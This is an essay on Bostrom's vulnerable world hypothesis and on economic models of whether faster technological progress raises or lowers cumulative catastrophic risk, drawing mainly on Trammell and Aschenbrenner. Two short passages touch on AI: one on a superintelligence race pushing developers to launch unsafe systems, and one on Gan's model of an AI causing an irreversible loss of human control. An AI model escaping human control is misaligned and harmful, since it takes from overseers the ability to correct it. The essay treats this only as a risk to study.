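Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in policing and government, and the occasional destruction of whole regions would be enough. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if premise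 2, that technical power brings the means to destroy everyone, is false. Bostrom mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but does not defend it separately. He regards even the weaker version as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can bring it about. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still qualify. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this quite qualifies. A germ that took the same work to make but could kill billions after a single release would qualify. So would hydrogen bombs that anyone could make at the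 kitchen sink, because hundreds of people, acting separately, might each destroy a city. As evidence that such people exist, Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Aum's case also shows how much technical difficulty can protect us. The cult had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain and made nobody seriously ill.

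In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, even if their motives are ordinary. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate even after a nuclear attack, partly because its missile submarines were so hard to find, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. In a crisis, each side might then have attacked for fear that the other was about to. The real situation may have been close to this, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet claimed that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent AI could create a similar trap, in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to a more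 reckless competitor.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, or "worse global warming", a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that emissions cause 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. He admits that civilisation could probably never have arisen in such a climate, and suggests a more realistic case. Chlorofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases as well as a threat to ozone, and industry might have found uses for far more of them before anyone noticed the warming. Bostrom guesses that if an action would ruin civilisation once half the world took it, a saving of less than 1% of each person's income might be enough to tempt that many people.

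A Type-0 vulnerability, or "surprising strangelets", is a case of bad luck in which well-meaning and well-coordinated people wrongly judge a technology worth using. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment starts to convert ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but a calculation can have a hidden flaw. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Calculations before the first atomic test in 1945 had correctly indicated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

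All four examples describe things that did not happen, but they show that humanity's safety has depended partly on physical facts that nobody chose or could have known in advance. They don't show how common black balls are, and the lack of one so far is only weak evidence about the rest of the urn, because researchers can now attempt things that earlier ones could not, such as redesigning living organisms.

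### When many people have the means

Type-1 dangers grow as more people acquire the means, and a simple model shows how fast. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that N actors can each cause a catastrophe, and that each does so with the same yearly probability q, independently of the others. One actor refrains for a year with probability 1 − q, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is therefore

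1 − (1 − q)^N

Let q be one in a million, and suppose the number of actors who can afford the technology doubles each time its cost halves.

| Times N has doubled | Actors with the means | Risk per year | Chance of escaping for 50 years at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 0.4% | 82% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 1.6% | 45% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 6.2% | 4% |
| 8 | 256,000 | 23% | 1 in 360,000 |
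| 10 | 1,024,000 | 64% | practically zero |

The risk rises by a factor of several hundred even though nobody has become more malicious. If the cost halved every two years, starting from the first row, the chance of having avoided catastrophe would fall to 50% after about 16 years. Making q ten times smaller would delay that date by less than seven years. As long as the number of actors keeps doubling, even a large error about their motives changes the date only modestly.

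When many people can each take an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous design, the outcome depends on whoever takes the risk least seriously, even if they all mean well. Bostrom notes that if enough people can take such a step, someone is likely to do so even when it is very unwise.

The model's weakest point is its assumption that actors are independent. Suppose that q is zero in 99 years out of 100, and that in the remaining year someone posts a working recipe and q jumps to 1 in 10,000. The average is still one in a million. But with a million actors, a catastrophe is almost certain in the bad year and impossible in the others, so the yearly risk is about 1% instead of 64%. Actors may also depend on the same suppliers. If every would-be attacker has to order DNA from a few companies, governments can reduce every attacker's chances at once by having the orders checked, and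 Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored firms. Imitation raises the risk because one attack may inspire others, which matters with easy nukes because it would take hundreds of attacks to ruin civilisation. The formula does not fit a nuclear standoff, because each side's chance of attacking depends on what it expects the other to do.

The model also assumes that everyone who can afford the technology can use it, and Aum's failure with anthrax is a reason to doubt that. In the model, halving the number of actors halves the risk as long as the risk is small, but Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether the next such technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone, and over most of that range, halving the number of these people would not change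 the outcome.

### What humanity's survival shows

Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes provide a baseline for judging man-made ones. No list of them is certain to be complete, so Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked from how long humanity has already survived. With a constant hazard rate μ, the earlier formula for the chance of surviving t years reduces to

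e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. Counting instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers this second bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. The method covers even natural hazards nobody has thought of, and the looser bounds are consistent with the fossil record of other mammals.

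The same method reveals very little about recent dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude them because a survival record can only put an upper limit on risks that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and by the same one-in-ten standard, surviving those years rules out only extinction rates above about 2.8% a year. At 1% a year, humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving from 1945 to the present, so its survival is not very surprising. For a technology ten years old, the method cannot rule out a yearly risk of one in five.

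Survivors would also find no extinction in their history, whether the danger was large or small. Imagine a thousand planets where nuclear weapons cannot cause extinction and a thousand where they carry a 3% chance of it each year. After 81 years, all the safe planets and about 85 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants, and historians on all of them report that extinction has never happened. Someone who knew about all two thousand planets could reason that she was probably on a safe one, since safe planets outnumber inhabited dangerous ones by about 12 to 1. People on Earth have evidence from only one planet, and philosophers disagree about whether the same reasoning is valid for them.

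Survivorship could distort the 200,000-year record too, since only a species that lasts long enough to develop science can measure its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long science takes to develop. If extinction rates had been very high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, so their pasts would be short. A long past is therefore still evidence of low risk. In their simplest model, the correction raises the bound of 1 in 14,000 by a factor of only about 1.2. The correction would be severe only if science had almost no chance of developing in much less than 200,000 years. They find that implausible, because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. But this argument doesn't apply to the record of surviving nuclear weapons,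 because people already had science in 1945.

The survivorship problem is much smaller for catastrophes that leave witnesses. A disaster at Bostrom's 15% threshold would leave billions of people alive, so the absence of one since 1945 is real but limited evidence about how likely such disasters are. Researchers can also study near misses.

The claim that man-made risk exceeds natural risk therefore depends on judgements about particular dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and some scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, hold that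 nuclear war was always very unlikely. The claim that man-made risk is higher is still more believable than any particular estimate of it, because natural risk is so low. A man-made risk of just 1 in 100,000 a year would be nearly nine times the tightest bound on natural risk.

### Inventions that undo other inventions

Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, objects to the simplest version of the urn, in which every draw is independent, because one invention can change the colour of another. For example, cheap vaccines and better protective equipment would make an engineered germ much less dangerous. If every black ball has such an antidote, he argues, people should draw many balls at once, because the antidote may then come out together with the danger. If an urn held only one black ball and its antidote, drawing them one at a time would bring out the black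 ball first half the time, whereas drawing both together would be safe.

The advantage mostly disappears in a larger urn. If the pair is among 100 balls and people draw ten at a time at random, the antidote comes out before or with the black ball about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for single draws. With ten such pairs and single draws, the chance that every antidote comes out before its black ball is about 1 in 1,000. Tabarrok adds that faster drawing would shorten the wait for a late antidote. This argument depends on how speed affects cumulative risk.

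Tabarrok's claim that every danger has an antidote is also doubtful. It rests on the huge number of harmless inventions and on an assumption that a fully developed technology would be safe. But a large number of harmless inventions doesn't show that any of them stops a particular weapon, and nobody has yet found a dependable defence against a large nuclear attack.

Bostrom had already allowed for much of the objection. He says vulnerabilities can open and then close when protective technology arrives. He also suggests giving the balls in his urn textures that hint at their colour, tying some together with elastic bands, and replacing the single hand with a crowd of prospectors. His hypothesis still holds with these changes, because civilisation may reach a dangerous level of technology before it has the defence.

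### Knowledge as the defence

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch rejects the pessimism behind the urn. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that no law of nature prevents progress, and that people fail only because they "did not know enough, in time". On this view, a society protects itself by continuing to learn. Bostrom mentions that Easter Island's people may have ruined themselves by cutting down their forests. Deutsch thinks the deeper cause was that their society could not change, according to the Times Higher Education article *The Beginning of Infinity*.

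Deutsch also told Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that nobody can predict the future of civilisation, because it depends on knowledge nobody has yet. A forecaster in 1900 could not have accounted for nuclear power.

This unpredictability does not favour optimism, however, since future knowledge will include weapons as well as defences. Deutsch is right that a society that stops learning stays exposed to everything it doesn't yet understand, asteroids included. But the qualification "in time" matters a great deal, because a defence that is physically possible may still arrive after the weapon. In their debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), Rees was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. People often know how to solve a problem and still fail to solve it, as with carbon emissions. Deutsch could answer that knowing how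 to cooperate is itself knowledge. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect people to learn to cooperate before they learn to make the weapon.

### Surveillance as a source of catastrophe

Bostrom argues that general protection against black balls would require far more effective policing and global governance. For Type-1 dangers, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send police or a drone. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Governments would have to build the system in advance because a dangerous discovery might spread within days.

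Tabarrok replies that such a state would itself be a likely source of catastrophe. States caused the man-made disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. By Tabarrok's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world government that had to hold power for centuries would have reason to crush dissent, block inventions that might strengthen its rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons and AI for its own use. If a narrow group captured it, no outside power would exist to resist them.

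Bostrom accepts that even a system on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He suggests designs in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, though nobody has tried such safeguards on anything like this scale. He also argues that a system designed carefully in a calm period might keep a government from building a worse one in a crisis.

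The many-actors model gives a rough way to compare the two dangers. A world state with a 0.1% yearly chance of becoming a permanent tyranny carries as much existential risk as a thousand independent actors who each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone. If there are a thousand such actors, the state makes nobody safer even if its policing is perfect, but if there are a million, it is much safer than leaving them unpoliced. Nobody knows the chance of tyranny or the number of actors, which makes it very hard to justify total surveillance now.

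More limited measures are easier to defend. Bostrom recommends background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials and closer monitoring of disease outbreaks. Tabarrok doubts that governments can reliably tell dangerous research from useful research, but he accepts that moderate international policing might restrain the worst technologies without a global state. Bostrom cautions that such measures would cover only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

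## How to work out whether speed adds risk or only brings it forward

Tabarrok wants people to draw from Bostrom's urn faster so that the antidotes come out sooner, while others want them to draw more slowly. Both sides assume something about how speed changes cumulative risk. Premise 3, that speed raises cumulative risk, is true for some dangers and false for others, and a short calculation shows why. The calculation holds policy fixed, meaning people take the same precautions with each technology however fast it arrives.

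### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk grows with the time people spend in the dangerous condition. The EA Forum entry on the distinction gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the earth by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk, passes once people have introduced the new technology. The first atomic test, in July 1945, carried this kind of risk. Physicists had concluded that the test wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. If they had been wrong, it would have done so at once, and when it didn't, that danger was gone. Postponing the test by five years would only have moved the danger to 1950, unless the physicists had used the time to check their work.

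One technology often brings both. The test was over in seconds, but the arsenals that followed have exposed people to risk ever since.

Ord estimates that most existential risk is man-made, but his figures don't show how much of the man-made risk is transition risk. EA Forum contributors infer that most of it is, because man-made risks tend to arise from transitions. But arsenals and a lasting ability to engineer pathogens are also man-made, and they endanger people for as long as they exist.

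### Why faster passage lowers state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with pure state risk. They suppose that the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. A level includes everything people can do at that stage, so it may combine the means to engineer a pathogen with the means to detect one and make a vaccine. Let g be the speed of progress, dA/dt. Cumulative risk is then

X = ∫ δ(A) dt

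Crossing a small stretch of technology dA takes a time dt = dA/g. Substituting this turns a sum over time into a sum over technology levels, from the present level A₀ upwards:

X = ∫ δ(A)/g(A) dA

Each stage of technology therefore adds exposure equal to its risk per year multiplied by the number of years people spend in it. If people will eventually go through every stage, going through them faster reduces their total exposure.

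Suppose humanity spends 50 years at a yearly hazard of 0.1%, then 100 years at 0.3%, then another 50 at 0.1%, after which the danger is negligible. Cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.4, and the chance of survival is 67%. If progress runs twice as fast throughout, each period lasts half as long, cumulative risk falls to 0.2, and the chance of survival rises to 82%.

People living through the faster version would reach the 0.3% stage after 25 years instead of 50, and their chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years would be nearly 10% instead of 5%. They could reasonably complain that speed had endangered them and their children, but they would be wrong to conclude that it had made humanity less likely to survive in the long run.

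Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the size of the effect for a sudden leap. They assume a yearly hazard of 0.1% today, technology growing at 2% a year with the hazard rising in step, and a long-run chance of survival of about 65%. That baseline comes from a version of their model in which policy responds to risk, although the response begins only after the years in question. Technology then jumps ahead by ten years overnight and continues to grow at 2%. The world skips ten years of hazard, which would have added up to

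0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

Removing 0.011 of cumulative risk multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, which raises it by 0.7 percentage points to just under 66%. Right after the leap, the yearly hazard would be about 0.12%, a fifth higher than right before it.

The improvement from ten years of progress is small, and the loss from delay is equally small. A ten-year standstill at a hazard of 0.1% a year would add 0.01 to cumulative risk and lower the chance of survival by less than 0.7 percentage points. State risk of this size is a reason to prefer speed when nothing else is at stake, but a modest benefit from waiting could easily outweigh it.

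The result also requires cumulative risk to be finite. If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite, and it stays infinite even if we cross every level twice as fast. Nothing in the model so far explains why the hazard should fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that, if technology has raised the hazard up to now, following their result means speeding up "on the blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They then offer a reason for that hope, an "existential risk Kuznets curve" on which richer societies pay for more safety, but that reason depends on policy.

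A permanent acceleration can sometimes make long-term survival possible. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.1% divided by A, the level of technology, which is 1 today. If A increases by 1 every century, the hazard falls so slowly that cumulative risk grows without limit, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If A instead grows quadratically, reaching 4 after one century and 9 after two, the hazard falls fast enough that cumulative risk over all time is only 0.1, and the chance of survival is about 90%.

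### What standing still would do

Stagnation keeps A where it is, so the hazard rate never falls, and a constant rate above zero eventually ends in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's *Securing posterity*, written for general readers in Works in Progress, argues that a society that stops in the middle of a time of perils stays in danger until something goes wrong. His paper with Trammell adds a thought experiment about a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again. If the century were repeated enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

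This conclusion applies over an unlimited span of time, so the catastrophe could be very far off. At a hazard of one in a million a year, the average wait is a million years. That hazard is close to the tightest upper bound on the yearly risk of natural extinction, so an asteroid or a supervolcano might well come first. Stagnation at a hazard of 0.1% a year is a much more serious problem, because the average wait is only a thousand years.

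*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the objection that if risk is low today and would peak very high, it might be better not to advance. Suppose the yearly hazard is now 0.01%, and that passing through the dangerous period would add 2 to cumulative risk, which leaves a 14% chance of reaching safety. A society that stays where it is has a better than 14% chance of surviving to any date within the next 20,000 years. In the model, only those who care about what happens after that have a reason to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also note that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy if no safe state lies ahead and catastrophe is certain at any speed. A society with a permanent yearly hazard of 0.01% can expect to last 10,000 years, while one that progresses to a permanent yearly hazard of 1% can expect to last a hundred.

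*Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes the choice as a "risk-risk tradeoff", which is about right. Staying at the current level of technology isn't safe just because it's familiar, but it isn't always more dangerous than advancing.

### When the danger comes from the change itself

Transition risk works differently because going faster also means taking more risky steps each year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention work in a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI whose effects would be unknown but immediate. To model such risks, they let the hazard depend on speed:

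δ = c(A) · g^ζ

Here c(A) measures how dangerous it is to introduce the technologies at level A, and ζ (the Greek letter zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. Crossing one unit of technology still takes a time of 1/g, so the risk incurred over that unit is c(A) · g^ζ · (1/g). Over a given range of technology, cumulative risk is therefore

X = ∫ c(A) · g^(ζ−1) dA

Multiplying the speed by m at every level multiplies X by m^(ζ−1), whatever the form of c(A). So ζ alone determines whether going faster raises or lowers X. If a range of technology carries a cumulative risk of 0.2 at the present speed, the chance of surviving it is 82%.

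| ζ | Chance of survival at half speed | At present speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 67% |

When ζ is 0, the hazard doesn't depend on speed, which is state risk again. Faster research elsewhere doesn't make a warhead in a silo more likely to go off, so the sooner people reach a stage at which they no longer keep warheads, the better. When ζ is between 0 and 1, going faster raises the yearly hazard, but by a smaller factor than it shortens the exposure, so faster is still safer.

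When ζ is 1, speed only brings the risk forward, because each step carries a fixed risk however many steps people take at once. Ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of destroying the world leave about a 90% chance of survival whether they take ten years or one. The economist Charles Jones assumed this in his "Russian roulette" model of 2016, in which every new idea has a small chance of causing disaster.

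When ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the danger of each step. The ten experiments carry a 2% risk each, and the chance of surviving them all falls from 90% to 82%. This might happen because researchers start the next experiment before they have understood the last one, because a fixed number of inspectors have twice as many laboratories to visit, or because rivals skip tests for fear of coming second. Most people who think haste is dangerous probably have something like this in mind, so they are implicitly claiming that ζ is greater than 1.

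Stopping is different from slowing down, even when ζ is 1. A society that abandons the series after four experiments has a 96% chance of surviving, while one that spreads all ten over a century still has a 90% chance. Joy's relinquishment could therefore reduce a risk that a general slowdown would not affect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that with transition risk alone, complete stagnation is always the safest path, even for values of ζ at which fast progress is safer than slow progress. This is because a society that stops avoids the later steps, which a slow one still takes.

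Nobody has measured ζ for a danger that could end civilisation. In a field with frequent small accidents, researchers could estimate it by comparing accidents per experiment in busy and quiet periods, since that rate should vary as g^(ζ−1). If the rate stays the same when the amount of work doubles, ζ is about 1, and if the rate doubles too, ζ is about 2. The estimate might not apply to catastrophes, which may have different causes. Along with more work, busy periods often bring new staff and unfamiliar tasks, which could also affect the accident rate. ζ may also change with speed. Once people have time to learn everything they can from one step before taking the next, slowing down further would gain them nothing.

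### The safest speed when both risks are present

Most real dangers mix state and transition risk. The simplest mixture sets ζ at 2 for the transition part and gives all levels of technology the same speed g. State risk is then a/g and transition risk is b·g, where a and b are constants that measure how large each is at a speed of 1:

X = a/g + b·g

Raising the speed reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel, so that −a/g² + b = 0, which gives

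g = √(a/b)

At that speed, the two risks are equal. People who go slower stay too long in dangerous conditions, while those who go faster take the steps too carelessly.

As an illustration, let today's speed be 1, and compare a world where a is 0.16 and b is 0.04 with one where the two values are swapped. Both have a cumulative risk of 0.2 today and an 82% chance of survival, so the total can't distinguish them. Yet the first is safest at twice today's speed and the second at half of it. Choosing the safest speed raises the chance of survival to 85% in either world. The curve is fairly flat near its lowest point, so missing the safest speed by a factor of two in either direction increases cumulative risk by only a quarter. Missing it by a factor of ten makes cumulative risk about five times as high.

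A safest speed of this kind exists only if ζ is greater than 1. If ζ is exactly 1, transition risk is the same at any speed. Only the state risk, a/g, changes, and it falls as g rises, so faster is always safer.

The paper's emphasis moved in this direction between versions. In December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that even people who care only about cumulative existential risk should often welcome technological advances despite the short-term danger. Their December 2025 version describes a growth rate at which risk is lowest, and finds that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster development makes people richer without raising cumulative risk. Passages reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, explain when the safest rate is finite. If the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth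 increases transition risk and may do more harm than good beyond some speed. But if there is any state risk, the safest rate stays above zero.

Saying that the safest rate is "positive" is a weak claim. It rules out stopping for good, but a safest rate of 0.2% a year would also be positive, and reaching it would require a tenfold slowdown from today's 2%. "May easily be high" is stronger, but it depends partly on richer societies being willing to pay for safety, which the calculation with fixed policy leaves out. 2PM goes much further than the paper and tells executives that where danger already exists, slowing progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. Knowing this would require knowing that the world is now moving more slowly than the safest speed. The quoted passages do not establish that, and nobody has good estimates of a and b.

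It is easier to work out how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of the next big transition to be worthwhile. At a state hazard of 0.1% a year, a one-year delay adds 0.001 to cumulative risk. If the transition carries a cumulative risk of 0.1, the delay breaks even when it makes the transition 1% less dangerous. At a state hazard of 1% a year, it would have to make the transition 10% less dangerous. Someone who thinks the world is already very dangerous should therefore demand a larger reduction in transition risk from a pause than someone who thinks it is fairly safe, though people often argue the reverse.

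### When safety depends on the calendar

All the results in favour of speed assume that whatever makes the world safer speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample of their own in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is the product of the technology level A and a factor x:

δ = A · x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2)

The factor x shrinks as time passes, whatever happens to technology. They describe it as an index of policies and tools that promote safety ever more effectively but do not depend on the technology being accelerated. A treaty that takes a generation to earn trust might be an example, or a profession that learns caution only as its members grow old. More advanced technology is always more dangerous here. Now let technology grow as

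A = (1 + t)^k

The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k−2). Its sum over all time is finite if k is less than 1, and infinite if k is 1 or more. An acceleration that raises k from below 1 to above 1 therefore reduces the chance of long-run survival from a positive value to zero.

If t is measured in centuries and the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 has a large effect on long-term survival. With the lower k, cumulative risk totals 0.2 and 82% of worlds survive for ever. On the faster path none do, because the hazard falls too slowly. The difference is hard to notice for a long time. After 300 years the chance of having survived is 90% on the slower path and 82% on the faster one, and after about 10,000 years it is 84% against 17%. Because the hazard keeps falling on both paths, people on the faster one could correctly report that every century had been safer than the one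 before, even though their world would not survive for ever.

A less extreme version of the same problem is probably common. Take the earlier timetable, with 50 years at 0.1% followed by 100 years at 0.3%, and suppose a crash programme brings the 0.3% stage forward by ten years while the safer stage that follows still arrives on its old date. Ten years at 0.3% replace ten years at 0.1%, which adds 0.02 to cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish a temporary lead like this from a true acceleration and find that it could raise or lower risk, depending on whether the stage reached early is more dangerous than the one it replaces. The Manhattan Project looks like an example, since it brought the atomic bomb forward, possibly by years, and there was no comparable programme to bring forward arms control.

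The same reasoning can support delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Bostrom's distinction to AI and defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control. State hazard comes from operating existing models, and step hazard comes from training stronger ones. As with Jones, each gain in capability carries the same step hazard at any pace, so slowing down leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but people go on using the existing models. If these were the only effects of delay, it could only increase the risk.

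In Gan's model, delay can be worthwhile because laboratories can use the time for research that builds a separate stock of safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard of every later AI model. Delay helps much less if they spend the extra months serving customers. In the paper's main scenario, full-speed development over 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Starting development late and putting the spare computing power into safety research reduces the chance to 8%. The inputs come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, rather than from measurements, so neither percentage deserves much weight as a forecast. It matters more that the benefit of delay depends on safety research. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of this research removes, so nobody can say how long a useful delay would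 be.

### What the hazard depends on

Applying any of these formulas to a real technology requires specifying what its hazard depends on, and people who agree that a technology is dangerous often disagree about this without noticing. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3* distinguishes knowledge of a technology from its production and use. A civilisation that knew how to build nuclear weapons but never built any would seem quite safe, so the hazard may depend on the number of warheads rather than on knowledge of physics. If so, governments can reduce it without slowing research. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, by contrast, anyone could make a bomb from household materials, so publishing the method would be enough to create the danger.

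A practical test is to imagine that all new work stopped tomorrow. Most of the nuclear risk would remain, so it is mainly state risk. General technical progress would reduce it only by bringing forward whatever ends the standoff. If that is slow diplomacy rather than an invention, progress may not help much. The risk of an accident during a virology experiment would end with the experiments, but the risk from published methods would remain. People disagree about whether AI would remain dangerous, because that depends on what existing models can do when misused or when they malfunction.

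For the part of the danger that would disappear, one also needs to know whether each step would be safer if people took it more slowly. Knowing nothing about this is not a reason to speed up or slow down. Suppose the cumulative risk is 0.2 and ζ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Doubling the speed gives a 90% chance of survival if ζ is 0 and 67% if it is 2, or 79% on average. Halving the speed swaps the two figures, so the average is the same. Both averages are worse than the 82% at the present speed, so anyone who wants a large change of pace in either direction needs evidence about ζ, or about what people will do with the time.

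## How to judge whether safeguards keep pace

People respond to danger, so an analysis that holds policy fixed is incomplete. Premise 4 claims that they respond too late. Economists have given a reason to expect safeguards to strengthen as societies grow richer, while sociologists and lawyers have given reasons to expect them to arrive late. Both could be right, and the outcome would then depend on how late the safeguards arrive and how much the technology changes in the meantime.

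### Why a richer society may buy more safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, each advance in technology makes the world more dangerous but also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more to stay alive. The hazard rises at first because people are poor enough to want whatever the risky technology provides. Later they have most of what they want and a future worth protecting, so they accept costly safeguards and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is the existential risk Kuznets curve, named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in 1955 that inequality first grows and then shrinks as a country develops.

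In the model, A is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the fraction they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky activities. Consumption C is therefore A·x, and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. In the model, β must be larger than α, so people could make the world safer by holding their consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. If β were smaller than α, they could do so only by consuming less and less.

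Whether humanity can last indefinitely then depends on γ (gamma), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the benefit of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. If γ is 1, every doubling adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. With γ at 2, successive doublings might add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 units, and the total would never exceed 1.

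A planner who wants the most wellbeing gives up consumption until the last dollar does as much good in either use. In the model, that point comes when

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

The left side is the gain from a small percentage increase in consumption. The right side is the harm from the extra risk, which depends on v, the value of civilisation's future. If γ is greater than 1, v levels off because wellbeing has a ceiling, while the left side keeps shrinking as people get richer, so the hazard must shrink too. With γ at 2, each doubling of consumption eventually halves the hazard, and cumulative risk stays finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the value of consumption, and the hazard settles at a constant above zero. Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting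 indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from macroeconomics. Economists infer γ from ordinary choices about work, saving and risk, so nobody knows whether the estimate would hold in a world many times richer. With growth of 2% a year, the simulated hazard peaks around the middle of this century at a little under 0.2% a year. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption grows at only 0.8% a year while potential consumption grows at 2%, so the consumption sacrificed becomes enormous.

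Actual spending is far below that. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically to reduce existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of precautions against smaller disasters that also help against large ones.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some evidence for the general tendency, finding that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. The curve also gives the time of perils a better foundation than Sagan did because, as *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2* points out, a time of perils follows from a fairly simple model, without a long list of guesses about particular technologies.

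In the model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner, so none of this is an argument against regulation.

### What "optimal policy" assumes

The curve appears at any discount rate, so the planner in the model does not have to care much about distant generations. But the model assumes a single planner for the whole world who knows how large the hazard is and what would reduce it, and who changes policy as soon as technology changes, with no response lag.

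Carl Shulman, who has written widely on catastrophic risk, objected that the 2020 draft assumes away nearly all of the problem by having a single planner. Such a planner would never have paid for nuclear arsenals, and would have invested enough after earlier coronaviruses to stop COVID-19. Real governments buy dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, which they can fear at any level of income. Each country also gets only part of the benefit when it makes the world safer, and its politicians care more about their own term of office. Shulman argued that the world could have both very low risk and high consumption if states solved these problems, but getting richer won't help much if they don't.

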